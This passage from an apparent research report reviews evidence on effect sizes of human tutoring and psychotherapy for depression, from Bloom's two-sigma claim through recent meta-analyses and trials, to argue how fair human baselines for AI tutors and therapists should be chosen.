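Two meta-analyses suggest that the effect would be much smaller on a broad test. Nintil's *On Bloom's two sigma problem*, a review of the research, describes a 1990 meta-analysis in which mastery learning had an effect of about 0.5 SD on tests written by teachers or experimenters but only 0.08 SD on standardised ones. The 1982 meta-analysis found that tutoring had an effect of 0.27 SD on standardised tests. Adding 0.08 and 0.27 gives 0.35 SD for mastery learning and tutoring combined, less than a fifth of Bloom's figure. This estimate is rough because it combines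 averages from different sets of studies, but it is a more realistic baseline for an AI tutor that has to raise scores on a state exam.

Bloom would have objected to that choice of test. When the education researcher Robert Slavin criticised mastery learning in 1987, Bloom replied that tests written by teachers were better because they covered exactly what the teachers meant to teach. This is a fair point if the aim is to teach a particular unit well, but it doesn't justify using the same number as a measure of general achievement. According to Nintil, both men agreed that Bloom's form of mastery learning had no effect on standardised test scores.

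Slavin also thought that extra teaching time might explain much of the benefit. He found seven acceptable studies that gave both groups equal time and that measured gains beyond the material in the unit quizzes. The median effect was about zero. He accepted only studies of at least four weeks, a rule that would have excluded Anania's and Burke's.

The closest thing to a confirmation in Nintil's review is a 1986 study of mastery learning in Israel, by another of Bloom's students. The effect was 1.78 SD for pupils whose parents had not gone to high school and 0.66 SD for those whose parents had been to college. But the teachers were not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may have come from unusually good or bad teachers. According to von Hippel, nobody has replicated the two-sigma tutoring result itself.

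Some sceptics still believe gains of this size are possible. Nintil's review concludes that tutoring in general most likely falls short of two sigmas, but that very good tutors and very good software could reach them. Gains that large may be possible for particular skills, but for most school subjects the evidence points to much smaller ones.

### A target for software

Developers of teaching software adopted the figure early. In *Meta-Evaluation of Four Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Shute (1991) linked the promises of these systems to Bloom's two-sigma problem. Intelligent tutoring systems guide a learner through a problem with hints and feedback, and most of those in use before chatbots relied on hand-built models of the subject. By 2001, Albert Corbett of Carnegie Mellon University was claiming that such programs were "solving the two sigma problem".

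People also applied the "2 sigma" label to results that didn't fit it. In *Cognitive Science*, Chi (2001) put the gains from one-to-one tutoring at 0.4 to 2.3 SD and noted that people usually called this "2 sigma", although that figure is near the top of the range and the range also includes Walberg's average.

Because this baseline was so high, some researchers tried to explain a gap between human tutors and software that may barely have existed. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, describes the common belief at the time that human tutors had an effect of about 2.0 SD and intelligent tutoring systems about half that. One popular explanation was that human tutors respond to every small step in a pupil's reasoning, while software waits for a whole step or a final answer. If so, programs that discussed each small step with the pupil should close the gap.

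Researchers tested this with Andes, a physics program that responded to conceptual errors with a paragraph of text, by building a version that taught the same content through a typed dialogue. In three small studies that properly controlled for content, with 26, 21 and 12 students, the dialogue was no better than the text, and in one it was possibly worse. VanLehn pooled the wider research and found an effect of 0.79 SD over no tutoring for human tutors and 0.76 for software that gave feedback on each step. The software was therefore almost as effective as human tutors by the pooled estimate, though it fell well short of Bloom's baseline of two SD.

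The two-sigma figure also encouraged assumptions about what tutors do. In a later chapter, *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn reports that human tutors rarely diagnose a pupil's misconceptions or use sophisticated strategies such as leading a pupil into a contradiction. Most of the time they explain, ask simple questions, give hints and point out errors, much as the better tutoring programs do.

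### A target for AI tutors

Chatbots brought the idea to a much larger audience. In 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of the online education provider Khan Academy, introduced Khanmigo, an AI tutor built on GPT-4, in a TED talk titled *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*. He showed Bloom's hand-drawn curves, said that Bloom "had good data" and that personal tutoring could turn an average student into an exceptional one, and predicted that AI could turn the two-sigma problem into "a 2 sigma opportunity". He did not mention the retests or the three-week course. Khan Academy's summary of the talk, *Sal Khan's 2023 TED Talk*, also attributes the full two standard deviations to one-to-one tutoring.

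Khan spoke only of a chance of solving the problem and didn't promise that Khanmigo would raise scores by 2.0 standard deviations. But an audience that hears that figure just before a demonstration will naturally take it as what a personal tutor can do. Von Hippel called it rash to promise two-sigma effects from AI when human tutors had rarely produced them. He suggested that a gain of a third of a standard deviation on a broad test, achieved cheaply and at scale, would be a triumph.

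Researchers were still using Bloom's figure in 2025. *Perspectives and potential issues in using artificial intelligence for computer science education* (2025) presents AI as a potential solution to the two-sigma problem and cites an experiment in Nigeria as initial evidence. To solve the problem as Bloom posed it, an AI would have to match a gain of about 2.0 SD, so showing that pupils learn something from it is far from enough. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) credits Bloom with establishing tutoring as one of the best ways to improve learning, and says that matching human tutors' learning gains has been a main target of computer tutors ever since.

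Slavin warned in the 1980s that such a high target could lead researchers to belittle real, repeatable gains of 0.20 to 0.50 SD because they looked small beside Bloom's. He calculated that a reliable gain of 0.33 SD each year could close the typical achievement gap between lower-class and middle-class children in three years.

*StudentBench* (2026) cites Bloom's two-sigma problem as part of its motivation but does not depend on his number. It compares AI and human tutors on questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study, and measures both in the same experiment and on the same test.

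## Pooled trials and large programmes of human tutoring

Two years before Bloom's essay, a 1982 meta-analysis by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik found that tutoring had an average effect of 0.33 SD, about a sixth of Bloom's figure. The effect was much larger on narrow tests (0.84 SD) than on standardised ones (0.27 SD).

The best-known averages since then all fall between those last two numbers. Whether one of them is a fair human baseline for an AI tutor depends on the tests, the comparators and, above all, the size of the programmes it averages.

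### The averages before 2024

VanLehn's 2011 estimate for human tutors, 0.79 SD, is near the top of the range. It is a poor baseline for a state exam because it is so close to the 1982 review's average for narrow tests. An AI tutor that raised state exam scores by 0.30 SD would slightly outperform the human tutors in that review on that kind of exam, but would look like a failure compared with VanLehn's estimate.

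The estimate with the most influence on policy came from *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, a working paper by Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan that appeared in 2020, as schools were looking for ways to make up for pandemic closures. Its pooled effect was 0.37 SD. In the journal version, published in 2024 as *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, the effect had fallen to 0.29 SD across 89 randomised trials. The standard error was 0.029, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.34 and excludes the earlier estimate. Tutoring had almost the same effect in literacy and mathematics, at 0.29 and 0.27 SD.

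According to EdCentral, the published review excluded tests written by a programme's researchers or developers. This may explain some of the drop, and it makes 0.29 the more suitable baseline for a broad test. A developer who uses 0.37 as the target for an AI tutor is using a number that its authors have since cut by about a fifth. Tutoring still compares well with other ways to raise scores. Alongside the 0.29, Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring* gives 0.13 to 0.20 SD for smaller classes and 0.06 to 0.16 SD for extra teaching in the school holidays.

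### What the largest meta-analysis counted

Most of the trials behind these averages tested small programmes, while school districts wanted to tutor thousands of pupils. Kraft and colleagues therefore asked how much a large US programme should expect to raise scores on a standardised test. They narrowed more than 14,000 search results to 265 randomised trials, published between 1967 and 2023. An early abstract of the study gave 282 trials, but the October 2024 working paper uses 265 throughout. The *Review of Educational Research* published the study in June 2026.

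A trial qualified if it randomly assigned more than 20 pupils, or more than four classrooms or schools, and measured the effect on a reading or mathematics test. The pupils had to be of school age and live in an OECD country (the OECD is a group of mostly rich nations). The tutor had to be a person other than a parent and teach no more than eight pupils at a time. The team excluded software and books that pupils used without a human tutor, so the average contains no computer tutoring.

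The team also excluded comparisons in which the other pupils received something like tutoring, and comparisons between two kinds of tutoring with no untutored group. The pooled effect is therefore the gain over whatever the school ordinarily provides. A trial that compares an AI tutor directly with human tutors measures the difference between them instead. If the two did equally well, the effect would be zero, even if both produced gains 0.40 SD larger than ordinary lessons.

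Where they could, Kraft and colleagues used the effect of offering tutoring, which includes pupils who never turned up. Researchers call this the intent-to-treat effect. The effect of actually receiving tutoring is larger, and if the offer does nothing for pupils who never attend, the two are related as follows:

$$\text{effect of receiving} = \frac{\text{effect of offering}}{p_T - p_C}$$

Here $p_T$ is the share of pupils in the tutoring group who received any tutoring, and $p_C$ is the share of the comparison group who received it anyway. If an offer of tutoring raises average scores by 0.15 SD, half the pupils offered it attend, and nobody in the comparison group does, the effect on those who attend is 0.30 SD.

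Loeb and Robinson explain in their handbook chapter *Tutoring* that the effect of offering tutoring differed little from the effect of receiving it in the early trials, because nearly everyone attended. The distinction matters more for AI-based and opt-in tutoring, where take-up is often much lower. A developer gives the AI an unfair advantage by comparing results for only the pupils who used the product with the effect of offering human tutoring. The advantage is greater if the regular users are also the keener pupils.

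One more choice concerns how sure the team could be of its average. The 265 trials supplied 2,223 estimates, because a single trial may report results for several tests. Those results tend to be high or low together. An ordinary meta-analysis would treat them as separate pieces of evidence and make the average look more precise than it is. Kraft and colleagues used robust variance estimation, which groups the results by trial. In its simplest form, the standard error of the average is

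$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\sum_i w_{ij}\,e_{ij}\right)^2}}{\sum_j \sum_i w_{ij}}$$

Here $e_{ij}$ is the deviation of result $i$ in trial $j$ from the pooled average, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of that result. The formula adds up each trial's weighted deviations before squaring the total. If a trial reports eight equally weighted results, each 0.3 SD above the average, it adds eight times as much to the sum under the square root as it would if the results were independent. If its results are scattered on both sides of the average, their deviations largely cancel out.

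The overall effect was 0.42 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.49. The prediction interval was far wider, from −0.31 to 1.16 SD. If the true effects of different programmes follow a bell curve, this interval implies that about one programme in eight does worse than ordinary schooling. About half of the trials behind this average tested reading tutoring in the first years of school, and 59% tutored fewer than 100 pupils.

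### The fall with programme size

The table shows the average effect in SD by the number of pupils assigned to tutoring. The last two columns cover only US programmes and standardised tests, which Kraft and colleagues consider the best guide for US policymakers.

| Pupils assigned to tutoring | All trials | US programmes, standardised tests | Prediction interval for the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
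| Under 100 | 0.55 | 0.44 | −0.35 to 1.22 |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 | 0.30 | −0.07 to 0.66 |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.37 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 | 0.16 | −0.47 to 0.78 |

The bottom row matters most for policy, but it is also the least certain. The team estimates that about three-quarters of US public school pupils attend districts big enough to need a programme of that size. Only nine of the 265 trials were that large, and the US figure of 0.16 SD has a standard error of 0.154, so its confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.46, a range that includes both zero and the overall average. The figure of 0.21 SD for programmes with 400 to 999 pupils is much more certain, and even its prediction interval stays above zero.

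Among trials published since 2010, the average effect still falls from 0.43 SD in the smallest programmes to 0.14 SD in the largest, so older and weaker studies do not explain the decline.

The type of test affects the overall average less than programme size does. Excluding tests written by the researchers lowers the average from 0.42 to 0.35 SD. But only about a fifth of the estimates came from such tests, so using one can raise a single study's result by more than this difference. When Kraft and colleagues held other features of the programmes and studies constant, researchers' own tests gave effects 0.22 SD higher than standardised tests. The total effect of a US programme with 400 to 999 pupils on a standardised test is about the same size. An AI tutor with an effect of 0.40 SD on its developer's own test may therefore be no better than an ordinary human programme with that many pupils.

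### Why larger programmes achieve less

Part of the fall may come from how researchers measure and report effects. The earlier comparison of journal articles with other reports gave mixed evidence of publication bias. Among the largest programmes the gap is wider, at 0.33 SD in peer-reviewed studies and 0.09 SD in the rest. Nine trials are too few to prove much, but the gap suggests that 0.16 SD could be too high. Small programmes also tend to select more similar pupils, which may contribute to the fall, but Kraft and colleagues could not test this with their data.

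Trials that compare tutored and untutored children in the same class can also miss part of the effect, because tutoring a few children may free the teacher to help the others. The Danish trial in *Helping the Many by Tutoring the Few* avoided this problem by randomising 81 whole schools, with 2,583 kindergarten children. Reading scores rose by 0.38 SD among the children targeted for tutoring and by at least 0.19 SD among children who never had a tutor. A trial within those schools might therefore have found only about half of the benefit.

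Spillovers from tutored children to their classmates are a good reason to suspect that some human baselines are too low. They are a weaker explanation for the smaller effects in larger programmes, because a large programme may cover more schools instead of tutoring more children in each class. Trials of AI tutors that randomise pupils within a class could miss spillovers too.

Larger programmes also tend to be less intensive. About 49% of programmes with fewer than 100 pupils were one-to-one, compared with 39% of those with 400 or more. When Kraft and colleagues controlled for group size, planned hours and many other recorded features, the link between size and effect weakened by roughly 30%, so programme design explains some of the fall in effects but leaves most of it unexplained. Loeb and Robinson give design a bigger role, attributing a substantial share of the decline to fewer hours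 and larger groups. The two accounts may differ less than they appear to, because the meta-analysis recorded planned hours and pupils often got fewer.

Comparisons between programmes can be misleading about the effect of tutoring hours. Programmes that planned at least 60 hours had the smallest average effect, 0.26 SD, while those with under 15 hours had the largest, 0.54 SD. This is more likely because intensive programmes take on pupils who are harder to help than because less tutoring works better. In four trials that randomly assigned pupils to more or fewer hours, the pupils with more hours did better more often than not. In one of these, an online programme in Italy, six hours a week produced 0.22 SD more than three.

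The pupils may differ too. In small programmes, 31% of pupils were still learning English, compared with 17% in programmes of 100 pupils or more. Small programmes also served more children with special educational needs and more from low-income families. Some earlier studies found that tutoring helps pupils more if they start further behind or come from poorer families. If so, a programme that expands beyond those pupils would have a lower average effect, even if every tutor taught as well as before. The evidence is indirect because the team compared the make-up of the groups, not how much each kind of pupil gained.

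The last explanation is that large programmes are harder to run well. A district can plausibly find ten excellent tutors more easily than a hundred, but few of the trials measured how well the tutoring was delivered. The best evidence comes from the large programmes that districts set up after the pandemic.

Good design seems to reduce the loss of effect in larger programmes. Kraft and colleagues looked separately at programmes that followed a package of recommended practices: tutoring in person, at school and during school hours, in groups of three or fewer, at least three times a week and for at least 15 hours, with a set curriculum. Among programmes that followed the package, the effect was 18% smaller in those with 100 to 399 pupils than in the smallest ones, compared with 42% smaller across all programmes. At 400 to 999 pupils, the effect was 44% smaller with the package and 54% smaller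 across all programmes.

Among recent US programmes with standardised tests and no extreme results, the effects of those with the package did not shrink as programme size rose to 999 pupils, staying between 0.36 and 0.39 SD. This is the most hopeful result in the paper, though the figure for 400 to 999 pupils comes from only 16 estimates. Schools also chose whether to follow the package, and a district that manages to follow all of it is probably well run in other ways. Only one programme with 1,000 or more pupils followed it all, so it remains unclear whether the effects hold in the largest programmes.

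Online tutoring needs particular care as a baseline because pupils also use AI tutors on a screen. The pooled effect of human tutoring was 0.07 SD online, compared with 0.44 SD in person. An AI tutor could easily exceed 0.07 SD and appear to outperform human online tutors. But that figure comes from six studies, most of them from the pandemic period, and the gap between online and in-person tutoring disappeared once Kraft and colleagues controlled for other features of the programmes. They knew of no trial that had randomly assigned pupils to one format or the other.

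### What a well-run large programme achieved

Saga Education's mathematics tutoring in Chicago high schools shows that a large programme can have a large effect. In the original version, each tutor worked with two pupils at a time, every day, as part of the school timetable. Loeb and Robinson report that taking part raised mathematics scores by 0.18 to 0.40 SD. These are effects of receiving tutoring, so they cannot be compared directly with the figures in the table above.

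Saga later tested a cheaper version in which two pupils worked with a tutor while two others used teaching software, and the pairs swapped the next day. According to the Overdeck Family Foundation, which helped to fund the study, this raised ninth graders' mathematics scores by about 0.23 SD at a cost of $2,200 a pupil. Because part of the teaching came from software, the result is a baseline for tutors with software, not for tutors alone.

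Even the larger trials before the pandemic took place in close to ideal conditions. The Hechinger Report notes that they tested carefully designed programmes, often with researchers involved. Older US government schemes paid for after-school tutoring across whole districts and states without that support, and did much worse. Their effects were frequently 0.10 SD or less. Attendance was poor, groups were often large and tutors changed, so the weak results may be due more to these problems than to the schemes' size.

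### Programmes after the pandemic

The US government gave schools $190 billion in pandemic aid, and by one estimate they had spent over $3 billion of it on tutoring by 2024. England and the Australian state of Victoria set up public programmes too. Kraft and colleagues reviewed evaluations of the largest efforts, none of which used random assignment.

| Programme | Pupils and period | Effect on mathematics | Effect on reading or English |
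|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville | Over 4,000 by spring 2023 | None on average | 0.09 SD |
| Four US districts | 2021–22 | Under 0.04 SD | Not studied |
| Eight US districts | Over 12,000 in 2022–23 | 0.03 SD, not significant | 0.07 SD, not significant |
| England, National Tutoring Programme | Ages 7 to 11, third year | 0.06 SD | 0.03 SD |
| England, National Tutoring Programme | Ages 14 to 16, third year | −0.01 SD | 0.00 SD |
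| Victoria, Tutor Learning Initiative | School years 3 to 10, third year | Not significant | Not significant |

The figures for the US districts include extra teaching time or small-group teaching as well as tutoring. Even so, the results are very consistent, and all are far below 0.29 SD.

Because pupils were not randomly assigned to tutoring, the evaluators had to estimate how the tutored pupils would have done without it. In the four-district study, they predicted each pupil's score from earlier results and attributed any difference between the predicted and actual scores to the programme. In England and Victoria, the evaluators gave more weight to untutored pupils who resembled the tutored ones, including in their earlier scores. The Nashville team used an event study, which follows the same pupils' scores before and after tutoring began and compares the change with that of other pupils.

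All of these methods can go wrong if schools chose pupils for reasons that the data don't record. Suppose a teacher recommends a girl for tutoring because she has fallen behind since last summer's exam. The evaluators match her with a classmate who got the same score in that exam but hasn't fallen behind. If tutoring brings her back level with him, the study finds no benefit, even though the tutor helped her. The study can also overstate the benefit if keen pupils, who would have improved anyway, are more likely to attend. A sample of 12,000 makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct either error.

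However, there were obvious practical reasons for the weak results. In the US districts, fewer pupils took part than leaders had intended, and for less time. The few programmes there that raised scores were small. Chalkbeat's *the rise and fall of high dosage tutoring* describes how Nashville first looked for volunteers, retired teachers and college students, but struggled to find and train them. The district eventually relied mainly on its own staff, who had little free time during the day, so many sessions took place before or after school. In Denver, one tutoring company could not find enough qualified tutors. Another taught online, which made hiring easier, but pupils often missed the sessions.

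### Randomised results from 2025 and 2026

*Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger test. It covers eight US school systems, including Chicago, Miami and schools throughout New Mexico, and analyses results for 16,435 pupils in 2023–24. Schools offered a standard version of tutoring, with three or four pupils per tutor, at about $2,000 per pupil, or a cheaper version, usually with more pupils per tutor and some teaching software, at about $1,200.

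| | Standard version | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned pupils who attended at least once | 86% | 79% |
| Comparison pupils who received tutoring | 3% | 3% |
| Average tutoring for those who attended | 17 hours | 13 hours |
| Effect of offering tutoring | 0.046 SD | 0.065 SD |
| Effect of receiving tutoring | 0.055 SD | 0.085 SD |

The last two rows use the formula given earlier. For the standard version, dividing 0.046 by the difference in attendance (about 0.83) gives 0.055. Most pupils attended at least once, so poor take-up explains very little of the small effect.

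Both effects were statistically significant, and Bhatt and colleagues equated them to one to two months of extra learning. The reported p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.08 SD for offering the standard version and 0.03 to 0.10 SD for the cheaper one. Both intervals lie below the meta-analysis's estimate of 0.16 SD for very large US programmes. Since schools assigned pupils, classes or year groups at random, hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the results. The trial therefore makes the small effects in Nashville and elsewhere more believable.

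The cheaper version's 0.085 SD is unsuitable as a baseline for human tutors because it partly reflects the use of software. In Greenville, South Carolina, which supplied about a fifth of the pupils assigned to that version, the cheaper version was software with no tutor. The result therefore does not prove that less tutoring works just as well. The standard version's 0.055 SD is not affected by this substitution.

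Bhatt and colleagues argue that the main problem was too little tutoring. Pupils in the earlier Saga studies received between 34 and 82 hours a year, two to six times as much as pupils in these programmes. School systems set lower targets than Saga had, then missed them, partly because tutoring competed with everything else that pupils needed after the pandemic. Sites that provided more minutes of tutoring tended to have larger gains, and the gain per minute was about the same as in the Saga studies. The researchers conclude that tutoring still works and that schools need to provide more of it.

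This is a reasonable reading, but the trial did not randomise the number of minutes. Sites that delivered more tutoring may also have had better tutors or better-organised schools. The researchers also drew their lines through zero, which assumes that gains rise in proportion to time. The rate itself is uncertain. The standard version produced about 0.003 SD per hour and the cheaper one about 0.006, so 50 hours might raise scores by roughly 0.16 SD or 0.32 SD, depending on which rate is right.

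The comparison group had also changed. The Hechinger Report notes that in earlier trials pupils without tutors often got no extra help, while after the pandemic many schools gave all pupils extra mathematics and reading periods. More than three-quarters of the pupils in the new trial had access to teaching software. An AI tutor tested in the same schools would also be compared with pupils who get this extra help, so its result would not be comparable with results for human tutors from before the pandemic.

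*Why Hasn't Tutoring Been More Effective?* (Schwartz, 2025) reports on a smaller evaluation, by researchers at Stanford's SCALE Initiative, of two programmes in a large urban district. One taught early reading to 270 children and the other early mathematics to about 1,000. Neither raised scores overall. On average, children received about 30% of the recommended reading sessions and 36% of the mathematics sessions. Almost half of the children who should have had a mathematics tutor never got one, because administrators had not told their teachers that they were supposed to take part.

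In mathematics, children's scores began to improve once they had attended at least half of the planned sessions, and those who attended more gained more. The schools that delivered more sessions also set aside daily time for tutors and teachers to plan together, so some of the gain may have come from better organisation.

Extra reading sessions did not help on average, so more hours are not always enough. All the children started with the most basic sounds, whatever they already knew, and only the lower-achieving ones made some progress. *About tutoring* (Pedro, 2026) describes a study by Elizabeth Huffaker, who led the SCALE research, and four colleagues, in which a large online programme also had no positive effects.

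Other recent results are better. Kraft and colleagues list four trials since the pandemic, one of them large, with effects similar to their own estimates of 0.16 to 0.21 SD. Schwartz (2026), in *Can Lighter-Touch Tutoring Programs Benefit Kids Too?*, reports lasting gains from a short programme held in the classroom. If such programmes keep working as they grow, they could avoid some of the timetable problems that reduced pupils' tutoring hours elsewhere.

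Many supporters of tutoring respond to the weak results by saying that tutoring works when schools do it properly. Kraft and colleagues call this argument circular. If programmes get harder to run well as they grow, then missed sessions and unfilled posts are part of tutoring at scale. They still consider tutoring one of the most promising ways to raise achievement, but Kraft told Chalkbeat that if he had to make the case again, he would be "more conservative about the effects that we might expect".

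The same rule should apply to an AI tutor. If its developer counts every pupil offered the product, a fair human baseline is the eight-site trial's 0.046 SD for a hastily built national effort, or 0.21 SD for a typical US programme with several hundred pupils. If the developer counts only pupils who used the AI for 50 hours, human tutors should get the same allowance, and Saga's 0.18 to 0.40 SD is the fairer comparison.

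## Psychotherapy trials: how the comparison group changes the result

Most tutoring trials compare tutored pupils with pupils in ordinary lessons, but psychotherapy trials have no standard comparison group. Some put control patients on a waitlist, and others leave them with the usual services. The measured effect of therapy for depression is about 50% larger in the waitlist trials. Researchers disagree about which result to believe and how much to correct each one for weak methods and publication bias. Depending on the answers, the human baseline for an AI therapist could be anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1.0 SD.

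### How 0.63 became 0.31

In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck claimed that patients who had psychotherapy recovered no more often than patients who did not. Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass responded in 1977 with the first modern meta-analysis of therapy. They pooled about 400 controlled studies and found an effect of 0.68 SD, which put the average treated patient ahead of 75% of untreated patients and settled the question for most researchers.

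In *Was Eysenck right after all?*, Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2018) reassessed the effects of psychotherapy for depression, the disorder with by far the most therapy trials. Across 369 comparisons between a therapy and a control group, the average effect was 0.70 SD. Trials outside North America, Europe and Australia had reported larger effects, so the team excluded them, which lowered the average to 0.63 SD. The effect fell to 0.31 SD after they also removed the waitlist trials and every trial at risk of bias, then used trim and fill to adjust the remaining results for publication bias.

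Each trial's risk of bias was rated on four criteria: the researchers assigned patients by a properly random method, staff could not foresee the next assignment, the people who assessed symptoms did not know who had received therapy, and the analysis included every patient, even those who dropped out. The trials with the worst ratings had an average effect of 1.11 SD, and those with the best had 0.46 SD. Only 22% of the Western comparisons met all four criteria.

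| Type of therapy | All Western trials | After the three corrections |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| CBT | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Supportive counselling | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Problem-solving therapy | 0.77 | 0.20 |

The corrected figure for counselling is based on seven comparisons, too few to justify preferring counselling to CBT. The effect of psychodynamic therapy, which explores a patient's past relationships and inner conflicts, no longer differed reliably from zero. For several other types of therapy, too few trials remained to estimate an effect.

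Cuijpers and colleagues had earlier suggested 0.24 SD as a rough threshold for an effect that matters to patients. The corrected average is slightly above that. They concluded that Eysenck was probably wrong, but could not rule out that therapy does no better than spontaneous recovery. One reason for doubt is that patients always know whether they are getting therapy, and no statistical adjustment can remove the effect of the hope this creates.

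The corrections are open to question. Many older trials failed the quality checks only because their reports did not describe how patients were randomised, a detail researchers rarely gave at the time. Simulations have also shown that trim and fill is unreliable. But there is more direct evidence that missing trials matter. Some of the same researchers had traced unpublished therapy trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and including their results lowered the average effect by a similar proportion.

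### What happens to patients who wait

The 2018 analysis made all its corrections together, so it provides little information about waitlists in particular. The 2024 comparison by Cuijpers and colleagues, which covers 333 trials and 41,480 participants, is more informative. It also reports how much each group of patients improved between the start and end of treatment.

| | Waitlist trials | Care-as-usual trials |
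|---|---|---|
| Number of trials (three used both) | 141 | 195 |
| Effect of therapy against the comparison group | 0.95 SD | 0.63 SD |
| Improvement in the comparison group | 0.37 SD | 0.64 SD |
| Improvement in the therapy group | 1.52 SD | 1.44 SD |
| Comparison patients whose symptoms halved | 16% | 19% |
| Therapy patients whose symptoms halved | 42% | 36% |

The 0.63 for care as usual matches the earlier 0.63 from 2018 only by coincidence. The 2018 figure was an average over all kinds of control group, including waitlists.

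A larger effect in waitlist trials could arise because the therapy patients do better or because the comparison patients do worse. The improvements in the table help to separate the two:

$$\underbrace{(1.52-0.37)-(1.44-0.64)}_{0.35} \;=\; \underbrace{(0.64-0.37)}_{0.27} \;+\; \underbrace{(1.52-1.44)}_{0.08}$$

About three-quarters of the gap comes from the comparison groups. Patients on a waitlist improved by little more than half as much as patients in usual care, while the therapy patients improved by almost the same amount in both kinds of trial. (The total is 0.35 and not the 0.32 between 0.95 and 0.63 because the improvements use the SD of scores at the start of the trial, and because not every trial reported them.)

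The two sets of trials differed in other ways. Researchers who used waitlists were more likely to recruit from the community and to test guided self-help, in which patients work through a book or website with some support from a person. They were less likely to study depression around childbirth. When Cuijpers and colleagues adjusted for all the recorded differences, the comparison group was still clearly associated with the size of the effect.

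The proportion of patients whose symptoms halved was 26 percentage points higher with therapy than in the comparison group in waitlist trials, and 17 points higher in care-as-usual trials. Six points of that nine-point difference came from the therapy groups and only three from the comparison groups. The gap between the therapy groups is probably not a sign that waitlist trials recruit patients who respond better to therapy, because it reversed among the trials at low risk of bias. A more serious weakness in the evidence is that the difference in improvement between waitlists and usual care was no longer significant after an adjustment for publication bias.

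If the comparison group is the cause, one possible reason patients on a waitlist might improve less is that they put off getting better until their treatment arrives, perhaps by delaying a visit to the doctor. The waitlist would then create some of the benefit that the trial attributes to therapy.

The other explanation is that usual care works. Usual-care patients may be taking antidepressants or already seeing a counsellor, so they would improve more than people who get nothing, even if waiting did no harm. Cuijpers and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their figures are consistent with both. They also suggest that patients sent to usual care may be more disappointed than those on a waitlist. This would help explain the results only if disappointment led them to seek help elsewhere, since otherwise it should make them do worse.

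### The case for the waitlist

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need patients who receive nothing and expect nothing. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials*, a 2014 meta-analysis of 49 trials with 2,730 participants, supported the idea that waiting is harmful. (A nocebo makes people worse because they expect it to.) The meta-analysis estimated that the odds of responding were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waitlist.

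Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2018), in *Is psychotherapy effective?*, explain why they don't trust this result. None of the 49 trials compared a waitlist with no treatment directly, so the difference had to be inferred from how far CBT outperformed each in separate trials. For example, if CBT beats a waitlist by 0.9 SD in one set of trials and no treatment by 0.2 SD in another, subtraction puts untreated patients 0.7 SD ahead of those on a waitlist. This is valid only if the patients in the two sets were alike, and they were not. Patients in the waitlist trials had sought help for depression. Those in the no-treatment trials had not; they were students selected by researchers or people found by screening, and most had mild to moderate symptoms. More than half of them came from one trial, in which the treatment had an effect of only 0.17 SD.

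The 2014 result also disappeared when its authors tried to adjust for publication bias. The smaller ratio of 1.9 given earlier comes from *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials*, which used the same kind of analysis on more trials and so may have the same problem. It is therefore still unclear whether waiting itself slows recovery, though waitlist trials almost certainly produce larger effects.

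Munder and colleagues go further and argue that the waitlist is the right comparison for testing Eysenck's claim that therapy is no better than no treatment. If people on a waitlist do nothing about their depression, they show well what happens without treatment, whereas usual care often includes treatment. In one of the trials in the 2018 analysis, "usual care" meant drugs combined with psychotherapy, following the Dutch national guidelines. Waiting patients also improve by about 0.40 SD, according to earlier research that Munder and colleagues cite, so waiting hardly prevents recovery. Some may even feel better because they have been promised good treatment, in which case a waitlist trial would understate the effect of therapy.

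They also object to what the 2018 analysis counted as psychotherapy. At least 61 of its 369 results came from treatments that do not fit ordinary definitions. In one trial, the researchers gave depressed older people a self-help book and asked them to finish it within a month. Including such treatments matters even more for a human baseline than for the original dispute, because a human baseline should measure treatment given by a person. The 2024 comparison is better in this respect, since it excluded treatments without human support. But 22% of its trials tested guided self-help, so its averages still include some treatments in which the human did only a small part of the work.

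Munder and colleagues reanalysed the 2018 data. They removed extreme results, kept only individual or group psychotherapy for adults diagnosed with depression, and adjusted for publication bias. The effect was 0.75 SD against waitlists, 0.43 against other controls such as dummy pills, and 0.31 against care as usual. They did not use the ratings of trial quality because they considered them unreliable. Those ratings had excluded what they regard as the most rigorous psychotherapy trial ever conducted, but accepted a trial with a single therapist.

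The two teams both arrived at 0.31 for trials without waitlists, despite disagreeing about almost everything else. The match is partly luck, because the 2018 figure includes dummy-pill trials and leaves out weaker studies, while the reanalysis rests on 29 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.53. But the teams mostly disagree about which question to ask. Both sets of results are consistent with therapy having a large advantage over waiting and a modest one over the care that patients already get.

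The argument for the waitlist is persuasive as a reply to Eysenck, but less so as a guide to practice. Outside a trial, a depressed person who cannot get therapy has rarely been promised it for a fixed date. Some will do nothing, and others will see a doctor, take medication or turn to friends for support. A health service considering an AI therapist needs to know what the AI would add to whatever these people already do.

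### Thousands of analyses of the same trials

Because the answer depends so much on analysts' choices, Plessen, Karyotaki and colleagues (2023) tried to cover all the reasonable ones in *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression*. They started with 415 trials with 71,454 participants and varied which trials they included by type of therapy, patients, format, comparison group, method of diagnosing depression and required quality. They combined these choices with six statistical methods and kept every combination that included more than ten studies, which gave 4,281 meta-analyses.

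The average of all the results was 0.56 SD, and the middle half lay between 0.42 and 0.71. Ninety per cent were above the 0.24 threshold. The choices that analysts argue about did matter:

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Only waitlist trials | 0.66 |
| Only care-as-usual trials | 0.52 |
| Only trials at low risk of bias | 0.45 |
| A standard method with no correction for publication bias | 0.66 |
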